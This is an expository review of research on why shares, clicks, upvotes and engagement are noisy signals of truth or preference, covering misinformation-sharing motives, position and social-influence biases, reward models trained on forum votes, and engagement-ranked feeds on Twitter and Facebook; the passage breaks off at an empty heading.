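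A reader may share an unlikely claim over a likelier one because it would matter more if true. Suppose a reader decides what to share by multiplying the chance that a claim is true by how much it would matter. A claim with a 20% chance of being true and an importance of 10 scores 2. A claim with a 90% chance and an importance of 2 scores 1.8, so the reader shares the less likely claim. Shares can favour surprising but doubtful claims even if people do not follow this exact rule.

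People who worry about misinformation also share claims they are unsure about. *No one is immune to misinformation* describes a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, 24% of whom were willing to share possible misinformation. When asked why they shared information of uncertain truth, about 37% said it seemed interesting and 12.4% said it was entertaining.

The parent who forwarded the water warning may stand by that decision even after tests show the water is clean, because telling others about a serious risk was worthwhile.

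### Sharing what one thinks is false

It is easier to find out how many people have shared falsehoods than how many did so knowingly. Perach et al. (2023), in *Why do people share political information and misinformation online*, cite earlier research suggesting that 23% of Americans had shared a false political story, but that figure includes people who believed the story when they shared it.

In *Who knowingly shares false political information online?*, Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues (2023) asked 2,001 American adults directly about belief. Of these, 14% agreed that they share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false". The researchers interpret agreement as a careless disregard for the truth at best and an admission of lying at worst. But the wording "may be false" also covers people like the parent with the water warning, who is neither careless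 nor dishonest.

The 14% could be too low, because people who spread falsehoods may deny it in a survey, or too high, because others may admit to it as a joke. Littrell and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, and note that similar proportions admitted to lying in earlier surveys. Some people may also have chosen high answers throughout, since those who agreed with the statement tended to feel somewhat warmer towards both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and much warmer towards Vladimir Putin and the QAnon conspiracy movement. The figure also counts people rather than shares, so it does not measure how many shares are of claims the sharer thinks are false.

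Extreme partisans may spread even clearly false information to support their own side or destabilise their opponents, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) propose another motive in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*. They define the need for chaos as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures, and expect it mainly in people who seek status through dominance and feel marginalised by society.

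We would expect someone who wants to help a party to share rumours about its opponents, and someone who wants to bring down the whole system to share rumours about both parties. In eight surveys in the United States with a total of 10,921 people, Petersen and colleagues found that the need for chaos strongly predicted willingness to share hostile rumours, even after they accounted for partisanship. People with a high need for chaos were willing to share rumours about politicians of both parties, whereas party supporters preferred rumours about their opponents.

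An early version of this research, *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, links sharing these rumours to a wish to mobilise people against disliked elites, not to a belief that the rumours are true. It estimates that chaotic motivations have "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. The estimate covers people who have these motivations to some degree, whether or not they knowingly spread falsehoods.

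Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much partisanship matters. The consensus statement cites an analysis in which partisan motivation was the best single explanation for sharing misinformation. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) describes an observational study in which neither partisanship nor ideology reliably predicted willingness to share conspiracy theories. The results may differ partly because of the material studied, since many conspiracy theories accuse the establishment as a whole and sharing them does little to help either party.

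### Habit

A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers with little thought. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that likes and comments reward people for sharing until seeing a post with a share button is enough to prompt them to share it. If so, habitual sharers need not believe a story or want to impress anyone to share it, and they would share fairly indiscriminately, including stories that go against their own politics.

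Ceylan and colleagues ran four studies in which 2,476 participants decided whether to share headlines presented as Facebook posts. The researchers measured habit by asking participants how much they agreed with statements about, for example, sharing news on Facebook without thinking. In study 1, the 15% of participants with the strongest habits were responsible for 37% of all the false headlines shared. In study 2, the figure was 39%, or 30% when the researchers measured habit by how often participants had shared news in the past.

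Some of this concentration is expected, because people who share more of everything also share more false headlines. Stronger evidence for habit comes from study 3, where the researchers used a model to estimate that people with strong habits would share 16% of headlines that conflicted with their politics, compared with 3% for people with weak habits. But people with strong habits still preferred headlines that suited their politics, sharing 45% of them.

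In study 4, the researchers tried to create a habit. Over 80 headlines, one group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, another earned points for doing the opposite, and a third earned none. The rewards then stopped, and participants were shown 16 new headlines and chose which to share as they normally would. The group rewarded for accuracy shared 66% of the true headlines and 24% of the false ones. The group that had earned no points also shared 24% of the false headlines, but fewer of the true ones. After the training, the groups rated the importance of sharing accurate news similarly, so the rewards seem to have changed people's sharing but not their stated values. However, 80 trials in one sitting may teach people what the researchers want as well as forming a habit.

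### The dispute over the habit studies

Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, published in 2025, casts doubt on some of this evidence. Evaluators from its Transparent Replications project, which checks recent psychology papers, found so many problems in study 2 that they decided not to repeat it.

Study 2 randomly assigned 839 people to judge the accuracy of all the headlines either before or after deciding which to share. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that judging accuracy first reduced the spread of misinformation, except among the most habitual sharers. Their statistical test does not support this conclusion. They tested whether the benefit varied with habit strength and found no significant difference, which is the result they would have got if judging accuracy first had helped everyone equally. The evaluators then tested the 134 most habitual sharers separately and found no significant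 benefit, but the group was too small to reveal a benefit unless it was fairly large. It is therefore still unknown whether accuracy prompts work on habitual sharers.

The evaluators also found problems with the measurements. One of the four statements used to measure habit was mistakenly about reading news instead of sharing it. Most of the reported percentages were predictions from a model, and these differed from the actual figures by 15 to 24 percentage points for strong habitual sharers. The paper compared strong habitual sharers with "weak" ones whose habit score was below the scale's minimum. Some other numbers did not match what the evaluators got from the researchers' data and code.

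Careless participants alone could also have produced the main finding, because the researchers did not screen them out of study 2. Someone who clicked at random would score near the middle of the habit scale, which counted as high because most people scored very low. They would also share true and false headlines equally often, and so would look like a habitual sharer who ignores whether headlines are true.

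The size of the habit effect also depends on how researchers calculate sharing discernment. Suppose that each person sees eight true and eight false headlines. A frequent sharer shares five true and four false ones, while an infrequent sharer shares two true and one false. Both share one more true headline than false, and both make the right decision nine times out of 16. But the method in the paper compares odds:

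- The frequent sharer's odds of sharing are 5 to 3 for true headlines and 4 to 4 for false ones, so the odds for true headlines are about 1.7 times as high.
- The infrequent sharer's odds are 2 to 6 and 1 to 7, so the odds for true headlines are about 2.3 times as high.

People who share infrequently therefore look more discerning. When the evaluators counted correct decisions instead, people with stronger sharing habits still did slightly worse. Those with the highest possible habit score were expected to score 3.6 percentage points lower than those with the lowest.

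Counting right decisions also has a drawback, because someone who shares nothing is right half the time. When shares serve as feedback, the proportion of them that are true matters more. In the example, two-thirds of the infrequent sharer's shares are true, compared with five-ninths of the frequent sharer's. The 3.6-point gap may therefore understate how much habitual sharing would degrade a platform's data.

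Ceylan and colleagues rejected most of the criticisms. They said that the results hold without the misworded statement, that other versions of the model gave virtually identical results and that they had since obtained comparable results in studies with attention checks. They also argued that the evaluators had judged one study in isolation, and cited study 4 as evidence that habits cause the behaviour. The evaluators replied that they had rated how clearly the paper presented its evidence, not whether its hypotheses were true. They had also found fewer problems in study 4. The idea that some people share out of habit remains plausible, but study 2 is weak evidence that these people are much less sensitive to truth.

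### Is a share an assertion?

Asserting something means presenting it as true and taking responsibility for it. If sharing a headline were a form of assertion, people who share claims they doubt would be misleading their audience. Marie and Petersen cite research that gives some reason to see sharing as assertion, suggesting that people avoid sharing false news partly because it would damage their credibility. This implies that audiences hold them responsible for what they share.

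However, sharing a claim differs from asserting it in a basic way. Someone can share a headline about a bridge closure and add "I don't believe this" without sounding confused, whereas saying "The bridge is closed, but I don't believe it" does sound confused. In this respect sharing is more like pointing, which directs people's attention to something without making a claim about it.

People also share claims to get a second opinion. Among the newsletter subscribers, 38.3% said they did this with uncertain claims, about as many as said they shared them because they seemed interesting. As the post spreads, later recipients may see the headline without the original sharer's doubts. The platform records a share whatever the reason. Without a comment or some knowledge of the audience's conventions, the safest interpretation is that the sharer wanted others to see the item.

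### How large each motive seems

The evidence is strongest for the effect of audience, because researchers varied the audience at random in two experiments and sharing changed in both. In one experiment, the audience changed sharing by 12 points, compared with 17 points for whether a story suited the participant's party, though both figures come from imagined groups. There is also good evidence that people share stories because they would be interesting if true, as well as because they seem accurate, but the 37% of newsletter subscribers who named interest is only a rough guide to how common this motive is. Probably a minority of people share falsehoods deliberately, and the 14% estimate is uncertain because the survey question was vague. Habit may account for much of the volume of sharing, since a small group shares so often, but it could have only a slight effect on how well people separate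 true from false.

These figures cannot be added together, because they measure different things and one share can have several motives. In study 4 of the habit research, people with stronger existing sharing habits also cared more about attracting attention. Someone may start sharing surprising stories to win approval and eventually do it out of habit, with little thought.

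## Clicks and upvotes: position, unread items and earlier votes

People rarely look at a whole page, and they can click only on what they have seen. They also vote on articles they have not opened, and they can often see earlier votes. A click or vote can therefore reflect the page layout or other people's opinions, even when the person has no audience to please.

### Position on the page

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often, but clicked the top one far more.

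Google usually puts the better result first, so the students may have chosen well. To check, the researchers changed the order of the results in a second round with new students. Some saw Google's order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their titles and summaries looked. The counts below cover searches in which students who saw the original or swapped order clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

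| | Clicked on the top result | Clicked on the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges preferred the top result | 34 | 2 |
| Judges preferred the second result | 15 | 9 |

The students clicked on the top result more often even when the judges preferred the second one. Joachims and colleagues call this *trust bias*, because the students seem to have relied on Google to put the best result first. The numbers are small, but the students had looked at both results about equally, so overlooking the second one probably doesn't explain the pattern.

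The quality of the results still affected where students clicked. Those who saw the reversed page went further down to find something useful, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also settled for worse results than the other students did. People who click on a result, like people who choose between two chatbot answers, pick the best option available, which may not be good.

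### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Engineers can correct for part of this with the *examination model*, which splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant if seen)

P(seen) depends only on the result's position. P(relevant if seen) is the chance that someone who sees the result considers it relevant. In the simplest version of the model, people always click a result they have seen and consider relevant.

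Suppose 100 people search for a way to remove a wine stain. Result A is at the top of the page and result B is fifth.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| P(seen) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P(relevant if seen) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clicks from 100 searches | 27 | 18 |
| Clicks divided by P(seen) | 30 | 60 |

A gets 50% more clicks than B, although people who see B are twice as likely to want it. Dividing each item's clicks by its chance of being seen correctly ranks B above A. Each click on B then counts as 3.3 clicks, because only about 30% of people saw B.

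The chance that people see a result is hard to observe without an eye tracker, but Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, estimate it by swapping results. For seven days, a search engine for scientific articles swapped its top result with one from a random position among the first 21. If a result gets 20 clicks per 100 searches at the top and 5 in tenth place, then under their model people are a quarter as likely to see it in tenth place. These ratios are enough because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change which ranking is best.

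The researchers then trained a new ranking system on about 7,200 ordinary clicks weighted in this way, and it beat the site's existing hand-tuned system. They also ran simulations in which they knew which results were relevant. Adding more data barely improved a system trained on unweighted clicks, because every new batch had the same position bias. A system trained on weighted clicks performed almost as well as one trained on complete human ratings.

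In its basic form, the correction assumes that position stops mattering once people have seen a result, so it leaves out trust bias. The swap test accounts for some of this bias because it measures the whole drop in clicks, whatever the cause. But trust may help poor results more than good ones, and dividing by one number for each position cannot correct for that. The correction can also give too much weight to single clicks in rarely seen positions. If people have a 1% chance of seeing a result, one accidental click on it counts as 100. Engineers therefore often cap the weights, which reintroduces some of the bias. The correction cannot help results that nobody sees, because they have no clicks to reweight.

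Joachims and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, mistaken clicks do not change which ranking comes out best. Their proof assumes that all irrelevant results are equally likely to attract such clicks. A sensational headline on an empty article draws more mistaken clicks than a dull one, which violates this assumption. Even a perfect correction would only estimate how many people would click if everyone saw the item, and they would still be clicking before reading the page, possibly out of curiosity.

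The 2005 study had used a simpler approach that treats clicks as comparisons. If someone clicks on the third result but not on the two above it, they have probably seen those two and rejected them, so the third result counts as better than both. These comparisons agreed with the judges' preferences 81% of the time, not far below the 90% agreement between judges. But they can only contradict the existing order, so a system that learns from them alone tends to reverse the ranking.

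### Sharing links without opening them

Someone who sees an item in a feed may see only its headline. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) studied over 35 million links in public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of shares came from users who had not clicked the link. Political content drew more of these shares if it was extreme or matched the user's own politics.

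The researchers worked with data on groups rather than records of individual users. Each row in their tables covers one link, one month and one group of people, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a certain political leaning. According to Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, the columns include the number of users in the group who viewed, clicked on and shared the link, and the number who shared it without clicking on it. Researchers could not have calculated this last number by subtracting clicks from shares. If 100 people share a link and 100 different people click on it, the difference is zero, even though 100 people shared the link without clicking on it.

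Such data support claims about the total number of shares and comparisons between groups. They do not show that 75% of people share without clicking, because a minority of prolific users could account for most of these shares. Facebook also added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, note that sums over many rows remain unbiased, so the noise should hardly affect the overall figure. It matters more for estimates of relationships between variables, such as sharing and political leaning. According to *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, uncorrected noise can exaggerate, shrink or even reverse such relationships.

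The dataset also leaves out any link with fewer than about 100 public shares. Allen and colleagues compared it with December 2018 browsing records from a representative panel of Americans. Sites known for false or misleading news received 10% of the clicks in the dataset but 2.5% of the panel's clicks from Facebook. The 75% figure therefore describes widely shared links, which over-represent news and false news. The rate could be quite different for links to a friend's photo album or a local shop.

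People can share a link without clicking it and still have read the content. The headline of Dolan (2024), *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, equates not clicking with not reading, but Dolan acknowledges in the article that some people may share familiar content without opening it again. They may have read the story on the newspaper's own site, or written it. Facebook suggests that a high count may also point to an organised campaign to spread a link. Sundar and colleagues attribute sharing without clicking mainly to superficial reading of headlines and previews. This is plausible for much of it, but we can't tell from the tables how much.

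If someone shares an article after seeing only the headline and preview, the share reflects at most their opinion of those. An engineer who uses the share to label the full article is applying that opinion to text the person never read. The person may sincerely endorse the headline but object to the article after reading it.

### Voting on posts without opening them

People cast many upvotes as quickly as they share posts, even though an upvote looks more like a verdict. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recorded the Reddit activity of 309 registered users for a year through a browser extension that the users had agreed to install. Reddit shows posts as a ranked list of titles, and users can vote from the list. The participants voted on 41,540 posts and had opened neither the content nor the comments of 30,421 of them (73%).

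Almost a third of the voters opened fewer than one in five of the posts they voted on, while 17% opened at least four in five. Frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to vote without opening the post.

Here the researchers could match each vote to what the same person had done beforehand, so the evidence is more direct than Facebook's totals. The sample is weaker, because the participants were volunteers who knew that researchers were recording them. The extension also recorded only what they did on Reddit while logged in. Some may have already read the article elsewhere, and people don't need to open a post to get a joke in its title. Still, if being observed changed the participants' behavior, it probably made them more careful.

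Position affected these users too. They were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Most of them also rarely voted. For about half, votes made up less than 1% of their activity on the site, so a post's score mostly leaves out the opinions of people who read it without voting.

### Earlier votes

A comment's visible score also influences later voters. This is hard to show from ordinary voting records, because a comment with many upvotes may attract more simply by being good. To solve this problem, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 new comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They chose comments at random to receive an upvote or a downvote and left the rest alone.

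The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received an arbitrary upvote. This effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average than comments that had received no arbitrary vote. Arbitrary downvotes had no such lasting effect, because some people responded with another downvote while others corrected the score with an upvote, and the two reactions cancelled out. MIT News reports that upvotes attracted more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news.

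An early upvote could raise a comment's final score merely by drawing attention to it, so that more people who already liked such comments voted. The experiment found higher turnout, but the proportion of upvotes also rose within groups of users. Taylor (2013) concludes in a summary of the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that changes of opinion explain at least a significant part of the effect. The new opinions may have been sincere, since people often read a popular comment more charitably. But a voter who learned that the first upvote was random might well want to reconsider.

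Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They cast one random vote on each treated item, and returned after four days to read the score:

| | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments | No clear change in the average | 37% lower |

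In both experiments, one early vote could change the outcome, but which votes mattered differed. Users of the site in the earlier experiment offset arbitrary downvotes on comments, while Reddit users did not. One reason may be that Reddit sorts by score, whereas the other site sorted comments by time. An extra vote there changed only the displayed score. On Reddit it also moves the item up or down the page, where more or fewer people see it, so the influence of earlier votes and the item's position reinforce each other. The sizes of the Reddit effects are rough because a few items with enormous scores strongly affect the averages.

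### How much a hundred votes can tell

When voters influence each other, their votes partly repeat the same information. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent votes:

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between any two votes on an item that comes from influence and not from the item's quality, then n votes count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. If ρ is 0.1, 100 votes count as about 9 independent votes, and 1,000 count as just under 10. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people vote, so a score in the thousands may be little more reliable than one in the dozens. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that every pair of votes is equally correlated. Real influence is less even, since early votes affect later ones but not the reverse.

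A stray early upvote can also change which of two comments scores higher. Suppose one comment would have ended with 8 points and another with 9, but an early upvote raises the first comment's final score by 25%, to 10. Anyone who compares the final scores will conclude that readers preferred the comment that would otherwise have scored lower.

### From upvotes to training data

AI developers make this kind of comparison when they turn votes into training data. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, and forums already hold millions of answers that people have voted on. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used such data for *preference model pretraining*, in which a reward model learns from forum votes first and then from a smaller set of human comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WorldPM* that this helped the reward model learn more from a small number of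 human comparisons.

One of the forums was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Askell and colleagues scored each answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its votes and rounding to a whole number. They added a point if the asker had accepted the answer, and then paired answers with different scores. Rounding removes many of the pairs whose order a stray vote could decide. Answers with 8 and 10 votes both score 3, so they do not form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them.

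The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, applied a stricter rule to Reddit. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments, each pair replying to the same post, from 18 communities on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the builders kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. For example, if a comment from 9 a.m. has 40 points and one from 11 a.m. has 15, the two-hour head start may explain the difference, so they would exclude the pair. If the later comment has 60 points, they would keep the pair because that comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes.

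This rule resembles the search rule that counts a click only against the results above it. Both keep only the cases in which an item overcame a disadvantage, so both produce one-sided data. The winning Reddit comment is always the later one, so a reward model might learn to favour anything typical of late comments, such as summing up what others have said. The rule also doesn't correct for voters influencing each other after the second comment appears, so a late comment that happens to get an early upvote can still overtake a better one.

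Unread items are probably a smaller problem in these datasets than the 73% figure suggests. That figure is for posts, which readers have to open. The datasets use answers and comments, whose text usually appears in full next to the voting buttons.

Developers were still using forum votes in 2025. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. They drew two answers to each question at random and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. This basic rule does not account for which answer came first.

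Before choosing Stack Exchange, they trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested how often each version matched the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbot answers. Guessing would give 50%. The Stack Exchange version matched 62.8% of the time, the Quora version 60.2% and the Reddit version 55.1%. Upvotes evidently mean different things on different sites, plausibly because people on Stack Exchange vote on whether an answer solves a problem, while Reddit users also reward jokes and opinions they share.

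With more Stack Exchange data, the models became steadily better at spotting answers that contained errors or missed the question. The largest model also improved on tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. This is good evidence that votes carry information about correctness, at least on a site where many voters know the subject. The models' agreement with people's preferences between open-ended answers did not improve with more data.

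Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Voters on Stack Exchange somewhat preferred longer answers, and the models at first exaggerated this preference. Early in training, one model predicted the winner 82% of the time when it was the longer answer but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. The gap narrowed with more data, as the model learned other ways to tell good answers from bad. The models came to rely less on length, but many of the people and AI systems whose preferences they were meant to predict still favoured long or elaborately formatted answers. When the researchers adjusted for style, the larger models did better, but adding data still brought no improvement, and the researchers do not settle on an explanation.

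Alibaba's researchers also used the vote-trained model as the starting point for a reward model when training their own chatbot. The chatbot scored 1 to 8 points higher on five internal tests than one trained without it. But they note that developers can now check mathematics and coding answers automatically, which makes reward models less necessary there. Developers still need them for subjective questions, where training on more votes did not by itself bring the models closer to people's choices.

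## What people engage with and what they say they want

A person can watch a video to the end and still wish they had not. Correcting for the video's position on the page would not solve this problem, because the person chose to watch it. Engineers who train ranking systems on such choices rely on users' revealed preferences, but users' stated preferences often favour different content.

### Two selves sharing one feed

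*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a social media user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user actually wants. They introduce the model with the example of a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping that the host will not refill the bowl. A host who judges by the guest's behaviour will refill it. The researchers also assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour and not from chasing profit.

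The user looks at items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how visits turn out on average. The model needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
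- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once it loses interest, further items in that visit are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The researchers call this *moreishness*.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the reflective self would like to leave, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases gives the average length and value of a visit:

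length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.6 and q is 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average, for a total gain of 5 × 0.6 = 3. Now the platform chooses more and more moreish items, and nothing else changes:

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Value to the reflective self |
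|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | – | – | The user stops visiting | – |

The longest visits, in the fourth row, are worth nothing to the user, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. An engineer who sees only the length of visits would think that every change down to that row had improved the feed, until one more small increase in moreishness made the user quit.

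Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform had instead found items that held the reflective self's interest longer, raising q to about 0.86 with p at 0, the average visit would also have reached seven items, but it would have been worth 4.2 instead of 1.

Most real changes probably do some of both. Suppose that a change adds *a* wanted items and *b* unwanted ones to the average visit, while v stays the same. The visit grows by a + b items, and its value changes by a(v − W) − bW. The visit is therefore longer but worth less whenever

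b/(a + b) > (v − W)/v

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If 40 of every 100 added items are unwanted, the user is worse off, even though they wanted most of them.

Moreishness is not always harmful, because content that is hard to leave may also be better. If v in the example rose by the same amount as p, the value of a visit would rise from 3 to about 4.5 before falling. Time spent can also be misleading when the impulsive self plays no part. A repair tutorial stretched over ten videos keeps people longer than one that takes five, but each video is less useful. If v fell to 1.2 and q rose to 0.9, with p at 0, visits would double in length and lose a third of their value.

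### What a platform can infer from behaviour

Engineers cannot tell from the length of visits alone whether people stay because they are interested or because they find it hard to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also looking at how many people use the platform, since the reflective self decides whether to visit. Long visits combined with a shrinking number of users would be a warning that people are staying because they find it hard to stop.

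The specialists consulted by Cunningham and colleagues used retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, to judge other signals. This check works only if people know how their visits usually turn out. Someone who opens an app every evening intending to stay five minutes, and always stays an hour, may keep returning to visits they regret.

Asking people to rate their visits afterwards provides information that their behaviour does not. In the model, once visits are long enough, ratings rise with length if q is greater than p and fall if p is greater than q. Ratings that rise at first and then fall suggest content that is valuable but hard to leave. Platforms could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. In the third row of the table, users want to look at five items but look at seven.

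Platforms collect orders of magnitude fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose using surveys mainly to find out where engagement is a good guide to value.

### The Twitter audit

The model shows how engagement and value can diverge. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines whether they do on Twitter, now called X. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

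In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the chronological tweets reflect people's decisions about whom to follow, comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those decisions.

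The figures below show how far the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because platforms tend to keep algorithms that bring users back.

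People preferred the ranked feed overall by a very small margin of 0.06, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Those experiments measured time on the whole feed, so they do not show that the unwanted political tweets kept people there.

Other evidence suggests that hostile posts can raise engagement. The Decoder describes an experiment in which people who saw feeds with less political hostility spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. An engineer would therefore have judged the calmer feed to be worse by either measure. The participants may have given fewer likes only because they saw fewer posts.

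### A feed built from what people said

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each of a person's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

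But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other, so a Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how readers felt about either side.

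The shift towards content from readers' own side might be smaller on a real platform. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and engagement ranking had selected roughly half of them, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Breaking ties in favour of non-hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more content from their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and some may have tired of answering the same questions about 20 tweets.

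### Fast choices and favouring one's own group

Agan, Davenport and colleagues argue in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly than when they stop to think. Algorithms trained on quick choices would then learn a bias that those people do not want.

In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly gave each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty of time. Others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points.

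This pattern did not appear in a second experiment with 753 white men. The differences were 0.8 points when participants were not rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither was distinguishable from zero. So the evidence that haste increases favouritism in people's choices comes only from the first experiment.

Agan and colleagues also trained ranking algorithms on the choices. In both experiments, the algorithm trained on hurried choices moved own-group recommendations further up the list than the one trained on unhurried choices. In the first experiment, the gap between own-group and other recommendations was 2.7 places with hurried data and about 1 with unhurried data. In the second, it was 3.3 and 1.9. The second result is hard to attribute to haste, because the hurried choices in that experiment showed no more favouritism than the unhurried ones.

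The researchers then asked 662 American Facebook users to rate how much they wanted to see each of the posts by people in the first 60 items of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by people of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average than those by people of other races. The difference was 1.11 places among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims. They detected no favouritism in Facebook's friend suggestions, which fits the theory because people say they consider these suggestions more carefully than posts.

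For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that the person had reacted to or commented on. Posts by people of the user's own race made up:

- 45% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see
- 51% of the first ten posts that Facebook showed them
- 60% of the last ten posts they had interacted with.

The last figure partly reflects the ranking, because people can interact only with posts they see. Even so, an engineer who inferred what users wanted from these interactions would conclude that users favoured their own race, although their stated ratings showed no such preference.

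People might hide a racial preference from an interviewer, which would produce the same gap. Agan and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked had guessed. They also argue that people who disguised their preferences about posts should have done the same with friend suggestions. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, and people have less reason to be dishonest about that than about whose posts they want to see.

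### Why the two results differ

These results imply that ranking by stated preference would show Facebook users more posts from people of other races, but it showed Twitter users fewer tweets from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party partly on purpose, while Agan and colleagues studied a bias that people may not intend. If so, giving people time to think would reduce racial favouritism but leave much of their partisanship.

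The studies also used different material. The Facebook posts came from friends the user had chosen, including those of another race, and might be holiday photographs. Tweets from political opponents often attack something the reader believes, which is a reason to avoid them even after careful thought. People may also find it easier to admit that they would rather not hear from the other party than from another race. We can't tell from the studies how much each of these differences matters.

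### Newer studies of news readers

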